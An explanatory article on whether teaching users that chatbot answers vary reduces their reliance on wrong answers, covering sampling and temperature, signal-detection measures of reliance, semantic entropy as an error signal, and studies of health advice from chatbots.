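# Does teaching users that chatbot answers vary reduce reliance on wrong answers?

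## Why do a chatbot's answers vary, and how is reliance on them measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People now ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine, a friend or a doctor. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question if it is asked in two separate conversations. The answers usually differ only in wording, but occasionally one is right and the other is wrong.

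Researchers have tried several ways to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an answer that is wrong. Some teach people how language models work and where they fail, using a text, a video or a workshop. This is called an AI literacy intervention. Others add a warning, state how uncertain an answer is, or show several answers to the same question side by side. Any message or display that tells users that answers can differ is a variability disclosure. People can accept fewer wrong answers just by accepting fewer answers of any kind, so someone who has simply come to distrust chatbots will do well on a test that counts only the wrong answers people accept.

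### Sampling and temperature

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random using those probabilities. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), an explainer from a podcast network, compares the draw to rolling weighted dice. The model adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities, and draws again until the answer is complete. Each answer produced this way is called a sample, and asking again produces another.

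Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take a certain tablet with milk, and the probabilities for the first word of its answer are 60% for "Yes", 30% for "No" and 10% for "Usually" (the numbers are invented). If ten people ask, about six will get an answer that starts with "Yes" and three an answer that starts with "No". The first word matters more than the later ones because each later word has to fit the words before it. After "No", the model will most likely continue with a reason to avoid milk, which will read as smoothly as the reason that would have followed "Yes".

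Temperature is the setting that controls how random these draws are. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they are squared before rescaling, which turns 60, 30 and 10% into roughly 78, 20 and 2%. At T = 2 the model takes square roots instead, and the three words get roughly 47, 33 and 19%. The chance that two people get the same first word is about 65% at T = 0.5, 46% at T = 1 and 37% at T = 2. When T is close to zero, the model picks the leading word practically every time. A low temperature makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate, so if "Yes" is wrong, nearly everybody gets the wrong answer.

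Models now in use still vary in their answers. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six of them for six different numbers between 1 and 49. Each model received the request 200 times on 1 September 2026, each time in a new conversation and in one of four phrasings. Together, the models gave 1,184 usable sets of numbers. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna gave 8 distinct sets, xAI's grok-4.5 gave 93, and the other four models fell in between.

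None of the models came close to a fair draw, though. Almost 14 million tickets are possible, so 200 fair draws would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of containing a repeat. Each model's most common ticket made up between 22.5% and 68% of its answers; gpt-5.6-luna gave 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46 in 101 of its 200. Phrasing also had a large effect on how often tickets repeated. The most common ticket from grok-4.5 made up 8% of its answers to one version of the request and 72% when the request included the word "lottery".

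These figures warrant some caution. Żatuchin left every model on its provider's default settings, which the providers do not disclose, and did not check whether some providers had reused stored answers, which would exaggerate the repetition. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers. None of this undermines the finding that the answers varied. But because answers can repeat, a user who asks three times and gets the same answer has learned little about what else the model might have said.

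Lottery numbers have no right answer, so they represent advice poorly. The variation in ordinary advice can be small. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Nandi (2026) had seven models recommend what share of a household's savings should go into stocks. Repeating the same prompt moved the recommended share by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model, while changing the client's stated appetite for risk moved it by 24 to 35 points. On an easy factual question, there may be no visible variation. TWiT describes five new chats in which GPT-6 was asked for the capital of Australia and answered Canberra every time. Five chats are very few, but most users would try no more than that. Someone who has just heard that chatbot answers vary and tests the claim with this question could reasonably decide that the lesson was exaggerated.

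### What a single answer hides

An ordinary chat window shows one answer and doesn't indicate that the model could have given others. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) prints ten answers that GPT-4, a model now several generations old, gave to one small puzzle at a temperature of 1. In the puzzle, Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the correct answer is Clarissa. Eight answers name Keira first and two name Clarissa, though one of the eight later switches to Clarissa and another concludes that nobody has an elder brother. A user who saw only one of these answers would most likely have read that Keira has an elder brother, followed by a tidy paragraph of reasons.

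The tidy writing in chatbot answers is a large part of why people rely on wrong ones. People who are guessing often hesitate or speak vaguely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, so readers come to mistake polish for reliability. They add that better models do not solve this, since rarer mistakes in more convincing text are harder to catch. They propose, among other remedies, teaching users how these systems work and what their limits are.

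Someone who sees one definitive-looking response may assume that the model is highly certain and has a single correct answer to each question. The hope, which Swoopes and colleagues state most clearly, is that people who see the answers vary will understand that each is one of several plausible answers and adjust their trust to match.

Teaching users that chatbot answers vary does not tell them which answers are wrong, because right and wrong answers alike could have come out differently. Discussing a different kind of AI advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) argue that people need cues that change from case to case, because someone who sees the same kind of output every time has no basis for following it once and overruling it the next time. A lesson about sampling is the same for every answer, so it provides no such cue. To reject only the wrong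 answers, people need something else, such as their own knowledge, a check against another source, or perhaps disagreement between repeated samples, if disagreement does mark errors. The lesson might prompt people to look for such a cue, or it might leave them vaguely uneasy about everything the chatbot writes.

### Trust, acceptance and discernment

General trust, a person's overall attitude to a system, is easy to measure with a questionnaire but is a poor guide to what people do with a particular answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on the right advice. Someone can distrust a system and follow it anyway for lack of time, or like it and still catch its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore judge overreliance by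 behaviour, specifically whether the person went along with the wrong answer.

The opposite error is underreliance, rejecting an answer that is right. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Measuring overreliance alone doesn't show whether users have become better at spotting wrong answers or just more likely to reject any answer.

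H is the share of right answers that people accept, and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Underreliance is 1 − H, and overreliance is F. Discernment is H − F, which is zero if people accept right and wrong answers equally often.

In a hypothetical experiment, a control group gets no lesson and accepts 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. A second group takes lesson A and accepts 70% and 45%. A third group takes lesson B and accepts 80% and 35%. Both lessons reduce overreliance, and either could truthfully be reported as a success, but lesson A only lowers trust. It reduces acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten points each, so discernment, the gap between the two rates, stays at the control group's 25 points. Lesson B raises discernment to 45 points because people reject more wrong answers while accepting just as many right ones.

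If half of the answers in this experiment are wrong, both lessons lower the overall acceptance rate from 67.5% in the control group to 57.5%. Recording only how often people agreed with the chatbot would therefore not have distinguished lesson A from lesson B. A trust questionnaire might well not have shown the difference either.

### Separating judgement from caution

Psychologists have a more elaborate way to pull the same two things apart, which they call signal detection theory. The idea is that every answer strikes the reader as more or less believable. Right answers strike people as somewhat more believable on average, but the two ranges overlap, like two bell curves whose peaks stand a little way apart. The reader accepts whatever clears a certain threshold. Two quantities then describe the reader: how far apart the curves are (d′, pronounced "d prime") and where the threshold sits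 (c, the criterion). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the present notation are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(35%) is −0.39. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas for people who take advice from an AI system. A higher d′ means someone is better at telling correct from incorrect advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

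The control group had modest judgement (d′ = 0.72) and was fairly credulous (c = −0.48). After lesson B, d′ was 1.23 and c was −0.23. After lesson A, d′ was 0.65 and c was −0.20. The two lessons made people more cautious by almost the same amount, but only lesson B improved their judgement.

Lesson A's d′ has fallen slightly even though H − F is unchanged, because the two measures rest on different assumptions about which acceptance rates reflect the same judgement. On the bell-curve picture, people who only raised their threshold until they accepted 45% of the wrong answers would still accept about 72% of the right ones, and the lesson A group accepts 70%. Few experiments could detect such a small difference. It can grow when acceptance rates are near 0 or 100%, where a few percentage points change z a lot, and the two measures can then lead to different conclusions from the same data. H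 − F is easy to read off the results, while d′ stays the same when only caution changes, provided the bell-curve picture is roughly right.

### What people would have answered anyway

Both measures can count agreement as reliance, because a person who accepts the chatbot's answer, right or wrong, may already have believed it. Many experimenters therefore have participants answer each question alone, then see the advice and answer again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses this format with language models. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures to cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because the other cases do not clearly show reliance.

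Among people who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice, the share who switched to it is called relative AI reliance. Among people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice, the share who kept their own answer is called relative self-reliance. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

Suppose that, in the invented control group from earlier, the questions are yes-or-no, 70 people in 100 get them right unaided, and nobody abandons an answer the chatbot agrees with. When the chatbot is right, 80 people end up right, so 10 of the 30 who started out wrong must have switched, which makes relative AI reliance 33%. When the chatbot is wrong, 55 people end up wrong, but more than half of this apparent overreliance comes from the 30 who were wrong already. The chatbot misled the other 25. Of the 70 who started out right, 45 kept their answer, so relative self-reliance is 64%.

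Lesson A looks worse when measured this way. After the lesson, people end up right 70% of the time when the chatbot is right, the same as without it, and relative AI reliance has fallen to zero. The chatbot still misleads 15 people in 100 when it is wrong, so using it after lesson A can only lower people's accuracy.

The term "overreliance" is ambiguous for the same reason. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies it only to people who were right, saw wrong advice and changed their minds. By that definition, the control group's overreliance is 25 out of 70, or 36%, while by the simpler definition it is 55%. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing two studies has to check which definition each uses.

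The choice of format may also change the behaviour itself. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI system was right and people had judged otherwise, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When the system was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 80%. Using the formulas above, these figures give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to change their answers. Studies that count every answer a person goes along with can easily make people look gullible instead. This contrast arises partly because the pooled figures leave out cases where the person agreed with the system from the start, and perhaps partly because people defend an answer once they have given it. Few people write down their own answer before they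 ask a chatbot about a rash, which favours the simpler accept-or-reject format for studying everyday use.

Neither format fits real chats especially well. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's reply can be partly correct, that users may accept only part of it, and that influence builds up over several turns. Experiments that ask for a yes or no to a single answer produce clear measurements but lose some realism.

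### Why the error rate matters

Whether a lesson helps also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong in the first place. Call this share q, the error rate. People judge an answer rightly when they accept a right one or reject a wrong one, so the share of answers they judge rightly is

(1 − q)H + q(1 − F)

At q = 0.5, when half the answers are wrong, the control group judges 62.5% of answers correctly. The lesson A group gets the same score because it gains as much on wrong answers as it loses on right ones. At q = 0.05, when one answer in twenty is wrong, the control group scores 78.3% and the lesson A group 69.3%. People treat right and wrong answers the same way in both calculations, and only the share of wrong answers differs. Out of 1,000 answers at q = 0.05, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and lesson A makes people reject 95 more of the right answers and 5 more of the wrong ones.

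| | Control | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| Discernment (H − F) | 25 points | 25 points | 45 points |
| d′ | 0.72 | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| c | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Judged rightly, half of answers wrong | 62.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Judged rightly, a quarter wrong | 71.3% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Judged rightly, one in twenty wrong | 78.3% | 69.3% | 79.3% |

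If a lesson lowers H by a and F by b, people judge more answers correctly only when q is greater than a / (a + b). Lesson A in the table has a equal to b, so it breaks even when half the answers are wrong and does harm when fewer are. Lesson B doesn't lower H, so it can only help, but the gain is small when the chatbot is fairly accurate. If one answer in twenty is wrong, the gain is one percentage point.

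This counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in health they often aren't. Believing a wrong answer about chest pain could be far worse than needlessly doubting a right one. Weighting the errors by their harm can make lesson A worthwhile, but at an error rate of 5%, it does so only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is quite believable for some medical questions, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

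The same arithmetic worked in the other direction in an experiment by Mishra and colleagues. They had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was wrong about exactly a quarter of the cars. The group that saw only the system's verdict judged 61.8% of the cars correctly. Another group also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, each with an explanation, and judged 66.9% correctly. The second group scored higher mainly because it agreed with the system more often. Acceptance rose from 67.8% to 77.4% for correct advice and from 56.2% to 64.6% for wrong advice. If half of the advice had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have produced scores of 55.8% and 56.4%, which are almost equal.

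Many experiments on chatbot reliance make half of the answers wrong. F is measured only on wrong answers, so if just one answer in twenty were wrong, measuring it would take a huge number of participants. But accuracy scores from these experiments do not carry over to a chatbot that is usually right, and a lesson that looks harmless in the laboratory may lead people to reject good advice in everyday use. Accuracy at another error rate can be calculated from H and F, but the result is approximate. People who see wrong answers half the time probably become warier than they would with a chatbot that is seldom wrong, which would change both H and F.

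## Does disagreement between answers show which ones are wrong?

Teaching people to watch for varying answers can help them tell right answers from wrong ones only if the wrong ones vary more. Computer scientists have studied this link to build software that flags a model's errors automatically. Their methods compare more samples than most users would, so the results give a rough upper limit on what a person could learn from agreement alone.

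### Measuring agreement in meaning

The simplest method is self-consistency, in which the model works through the same question several times and the program keeps the most common final answer. Researchers first used this to improve answers to reasoning problems, but, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) recounts, others treat the agreement as evidence of confidence. If seven samples in ten give the same answer, consistency is 70%.

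Someone still has to decide when two answers count as the same. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the text varied substantially from run to run even at a temperature of 0.2. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a company's document-search assistant usually conveyed the same answer in different words. A check that compared the wording would therefore flag nearly every answer, right or wrong.

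Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, start by drawing several samples. They then take the samples in order and put each one into the first group whose first member means the same thing, or into a new group if there is no match. Finally, they work out p, the share of samples in each group, and compute

−Σ p log p

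Suppose ten people ask the earlier question about taking a tablet with milk. Seven are told yes, two are told no, and one is told to wait two hours. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Entropy and the leading answer's share don't always rank questions the same way. An even split between yes and no has a lower entropy, 0.69, even though only five people get the leading answer instead of seven.

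### How well disagreement picks out errors

The usual score for such a measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1.

Semantic entropy distinguishes wrong answers from right ones fairly well on ordinary factual questions. Yu and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on four sets of questions and got AUCs between 0.70 and 0.84 before any retraining. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports 0.72 to 0.84 on five sets, with the highest score on biomedical questions. In clinical question answering, semantic entropy performed best overall among the uncertainty measures compared in *Mind the Gap* (2025). Most of these models are small, so the figures may not hold for the large commercial chatbots.

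Disagreement therefore helps identify wrong answers, but not reliably. At an AUC of 0.84, a correct answer shows more disagreement than a wrong one in about one comparison in six, and at 0.70 in three in ten. If the previous section's bell-curve assumption holds, these AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 1.4 and 0.7. The lower value is no better than that of the invented control group, which had no lesson.

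Disagreement between answers is a noisy sign of error, partly because right answers vary too. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) attributes the uncertainty on TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions, largely to ambiguity in the questions and answers. A vague question about a headache could likewise produce several different answers, each right for some reading of it. Wrong answers can also agree, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to catch errors by comparing answers.

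### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is zero when every sampled answer has the same meaning, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) states that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous sets were wrong. The paper's figures imply that 44% were wrong for Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese factual questions, and between 14% and 25% for the other three combinations of model and dataset.

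Errors that repeat common misconceptions are even harder to detect from disagreement between answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular but false answers. The AUC was only 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for three other models, which is barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two of those three were versions of GPT-2, a very old model. Many false beliefs about health are popular, so this weakness probably matters for health questions.

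A model can repeat a wrong answer because sampling rarely produces an alternative when one answer has nearly all the probability. This can happen even when the model has learned very little about the question. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare a question that appears three times in a model's training data with one that appears 3,000 times. If the answers appear in the same proportions, their probabilities are the same, because converting the model's raw scores into probabilities discards information about how much evidence the model had. When asked to name an American president, Llama 2 gave its top choice a probability of only 0.377, since many names would be correct. It gave a much higher probability to its answer about the future of the universe, apparently because it had learned only one hypothesis.

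Training can also encourage a model to repeat the same wrong answer. Yu and colleagues point out that a common method rewards right answers and gives every wrong answer zero, so it doesn't discourage a model from settling on a single wrong one. When they added a reward for agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones, the average AUC for Llama rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

Some errors probably repeat because the model skips the same step each time. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4o-mini approving 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The model had checked the total against the 4,000 mg daily limit but overlooked the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. If it left out that check every time, asking again would not reveal the error.

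Asking a different model might help, though. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. If that holds for commercial chatbots, asking a second company's chatbot would expose more errors than asking the first one again.

### What disagreement tells a user

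Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and repeated samples disagree on 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Samples then disagree on 90 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so the chance of error among these answers is 50 in 140, or 36%. Samples agree on the other 810 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so the chance of error there is 50 in 860, or about 6%. Disagreement more than triples the initial 10% chance of error, while agreement lowers it only modestly. Checking for disagreement also misses half of the wrong answers.

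In this example, disagreement justifies checking an answer but is a poor reason to reject it. Someone who rejected all 140 doubtful answers would avoid 50 wrong ones but lose 90 right ones. They would judge 860 answers correctly, compared with 900 for someone who accepted everything. By the break-even rule from the previous section, automatic rejection leads to more correct judgments only when more than 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17%, of the answers are wrong. At the 10% error rate, it is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is easy to believe for drug doses.

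The invented numbers are close to some real ones. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tested Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small model with extra medical training, on 1,273 medical exam questions, asking each one ten times. It sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether the model gave them nearly every time.

| | Invented example | Medical model, temperature 0.3 | Medical model, temperature 1.0 |
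|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overall | 10% | 28% | 29% |
| Chance of error when samples disagree | 36% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of error when samples agree | 6% | 26% | 21% |
| Share of errors hidden by agreement | 50% | 82% | 45% |

At a temperature of 1, agreement hid a little under half of the errors, much as in the example. At 0.3, the number of errors barely changed, but agreement hid 82% of them because the model gave its most likely answer nearly every time. How much a user can learn by asking again therefore depends partly on a setting that most chatbot companies choose for them.

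The medical model was also wrong on more than a fifth of the questions where its samples agreed. That is far more than in the invented example, mainly because the model made more errors overall. A user who doesn't know a model's error rate can't tell which of the two cases applies.

### Repeated health questions

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, twice each, in separate conversations (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Physicians counted two answers as consistent if both would lead the patient to take the same action, even if they varied in length, order or detail. They counted answers as different if they disagreed on urgency, treatment, medication or anything else that could change what the patient did.

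| | Consistent advice | Clinically acceptable first answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 74.0% |

The most consistent chatbot was also the most accurate, but chatbots also repeated unacceptable answers, and a patient who asked twice would have had no warning in those cases. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 18 unacceptable first answers, and its advice changed on only nine questions. Even if all nine changes followed an unacceptable first answer, the other nine unacceptable answers came back with essentially the same advice. The same calculation gives at least 12 repeated errors out of 28 for Gemini and at least 16 out of 39 for Grok.

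These rates do not describe everyday use, because a third of the questions concerned emergencies, a far larger share than among the questions patients normally ask. The two rounds were also about ten days apart, and the companies may have altered their systems in between, so some answers may have changed for that reason rather than because of sampling.

Consistency can be high even when accuracy is poor. Kousar and colleagues asked eight models 230 questions, five times each, about whether someone could take a dose of a common painkiller. The models had to answer yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent, with 93.6% of its answers matching its most common choice for the question, yet that choice was right only 54.8% of the time. Consistency exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 points for all eight models. Having only three options inflates consistency somewhat, since at least two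 of any five answers must match. Many of GPT-5.6-terra's errors were on the cautious side. It approved only about half of the permitted doses, and 14.9% of the prohibited ones.

Sometimes answers differ in what they mention without contradicting each other. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times each and listed the diagnoses, tests and referrals that each answer added to the question. Two answers from the same model, obtained in the same way, shared on average a little under two thirds of the items that either had added. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, two answers shared only 17 to 18% of the pages they cited. Pu and colleagues did not assess which answers were right, and a missing item may be harmless. But if one answer mentions a possible blood clot and another leaves it out, two readers could act differently.

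Web search can make a model's advice less consistent. *ALLMTS* (2026) compared four ways of having a model judge how urgently a patient needed care, running 50 scenarios ten times each. The version that searched the web was the least consistent, and its judgement varied between runs in 13 scenarios. A version that followed written clinical guidelines was right on all ten runs in 47 of the 50 scenarios.

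### Do newer models disagree with themselves less?

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. They gave each model 45 descriptions of real symptoms, ten times each, and asked it to recommend emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.84 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.97 for GPT-4.5-preview, 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning and 0.85 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. They found no clear trend over time.

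More variation sometimes made errors easier to detect. GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong on every run in 22 of the 45 cases and switched between right and wrong advice in five. The later reasoning model o4-mini-high was wrong on every run in four cases and switched in 20, so asking again was much more likely to reveal its errors. GPT-4.5-preview was either always right or always wrong on each case, so asking again would have revealed none of its errors.

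Taking the most common of the ten recommendations did not improve accuracy, which fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. Most of the models' errors were recommendations for care that was too urgent, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the ten recommendations share. GPT-5.2 made 217 errors in 450 runs with reasoning switched on, and 216 of those errors were too urgent.

A model's consistency also doesn't show whether it is reliable. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent model and the least accurate. For 77 of 200 medical exam questions, it chose the same wrong option in all five phrasings. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied medical concepts more consistently across related questions were more prone to known medical mistakes, even after adjusting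 for their exam scores. Both studies compared different models, and they varied the phrasing rather than sampling repeated answers to the same prompt. Disagreement among a single model's answers can still indicate which ones are weaker.

Disagreement between answers may reveal a smaller share of errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. Errors that varied were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Kopka and colleagues' results for o4-mini-high suggest the opposite, but they compared successive models on medical judgement, while Tan and colleagues compared model sizes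 on factual questions. If the pattern Tan and colleagues found holds for today's chatbots, they will be wrong less often, but a larger share of their errors will stay the same however many times someone asks.

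## What do people do with wrong chatbot answers when nobody has taught them anything?

Any lesson about chatbots has to improve on what people do untaught. Untaught users accept many wrong answers, but they also fail to get good advice from chatbots that could have given it. A lesson that only made them warier would not help with the second problem.

### Asking about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient in one or two scenarios, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

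Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
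| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named a relevant condition | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

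Part of the loss came before users had an answer to judge. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

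The rest of the loss came when users chose their final answers. A relevant condition appeared in about two thirds or more of the conversations, but roughly half or more of the users who saw one left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were relevant, less than five percentage points better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

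Users did not seem to notice how little the chatbot had helped. The GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although it had been no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying the conditions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Two people in the trial, both playing a patient with bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, so the difference in advice may not be due to random sampling.

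Random sampling probably explains little of why some users did well and others badly. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient ten times for each of 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of the combinations, the ten runs were either all right or all wrong about the level of care. Real users' results varied far more. GPT-4o describes symptoms more uniformly than people do, so most of the extra variation presumably came from what people typed and how they interpreted the replies, which a lesson about sampling would not address.

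Newer models might recover some of the missing information by asking better questions. It is harder to predict whether users would then choose better among the models' suggestions, and Bean and colleagues leave that question open. Their participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might either read the reply more carefully or panic.

### Judging a finished answer

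Most conversations in the trial mixed good and bad suggestions, so it is hard to compare how people treated right and wrong advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared the two more directly. The researchers collected 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. The researchers then ran three experiments with 300 non-experts in total, about 100 in each. Every participant read ten question-and-answer pairs.

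In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they saw no source and said whether each answer was valid. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. In the notation used earlier, H is 95% and F is 87%, so discernment is only 8 points. d′ is about 0.5 and c is about −1.4, so these readers were slightly worse than the invented control group at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and much more inclined to accept any answer. They rated their willingness to follow the advice at 4.00 out of 5 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for inaccurate ones, and the differences between types of answer were not statistically significant.

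Clear writing probably helped the AI answers. Participants in the second experiment found the doctors' replies harder to understand, and the published examples of those replies include typos and clipped sentences. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained the usual treatment, while GPT-3 replied fluently that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

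The 87% figure probably overstates how gullible people were. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse, so some were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI system had written the answers. Six other physicians who rated answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's and the doctors'. People may therefore have been right to accept some of the supposedly inaccurate answers.

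In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect, except that crediting a doctor raised trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the inaccurate ones. Readers may therefore have picked up some difference in quality that they didn't act on.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Someone who rejects a chatbot's answer often has no other answer and has to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit this when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the model they used,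 Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

In one of the experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI tool and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across all the experiments, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. People in one experiment also rated their confidence, and access to AI raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

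People used the AI's answers in place of what they knew, as well as to fill gaps in their knowledge. Participants were randomly assigned to get the tool, so the group that got it would also have been right about 27.5% of the time without it. With the tool, they still gave at most about a third of those correct answers. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people kept 80% of their correct answers when given wrong advice. The tasks were very different, and the film participants could also look at the AI's answer before settling on their own.

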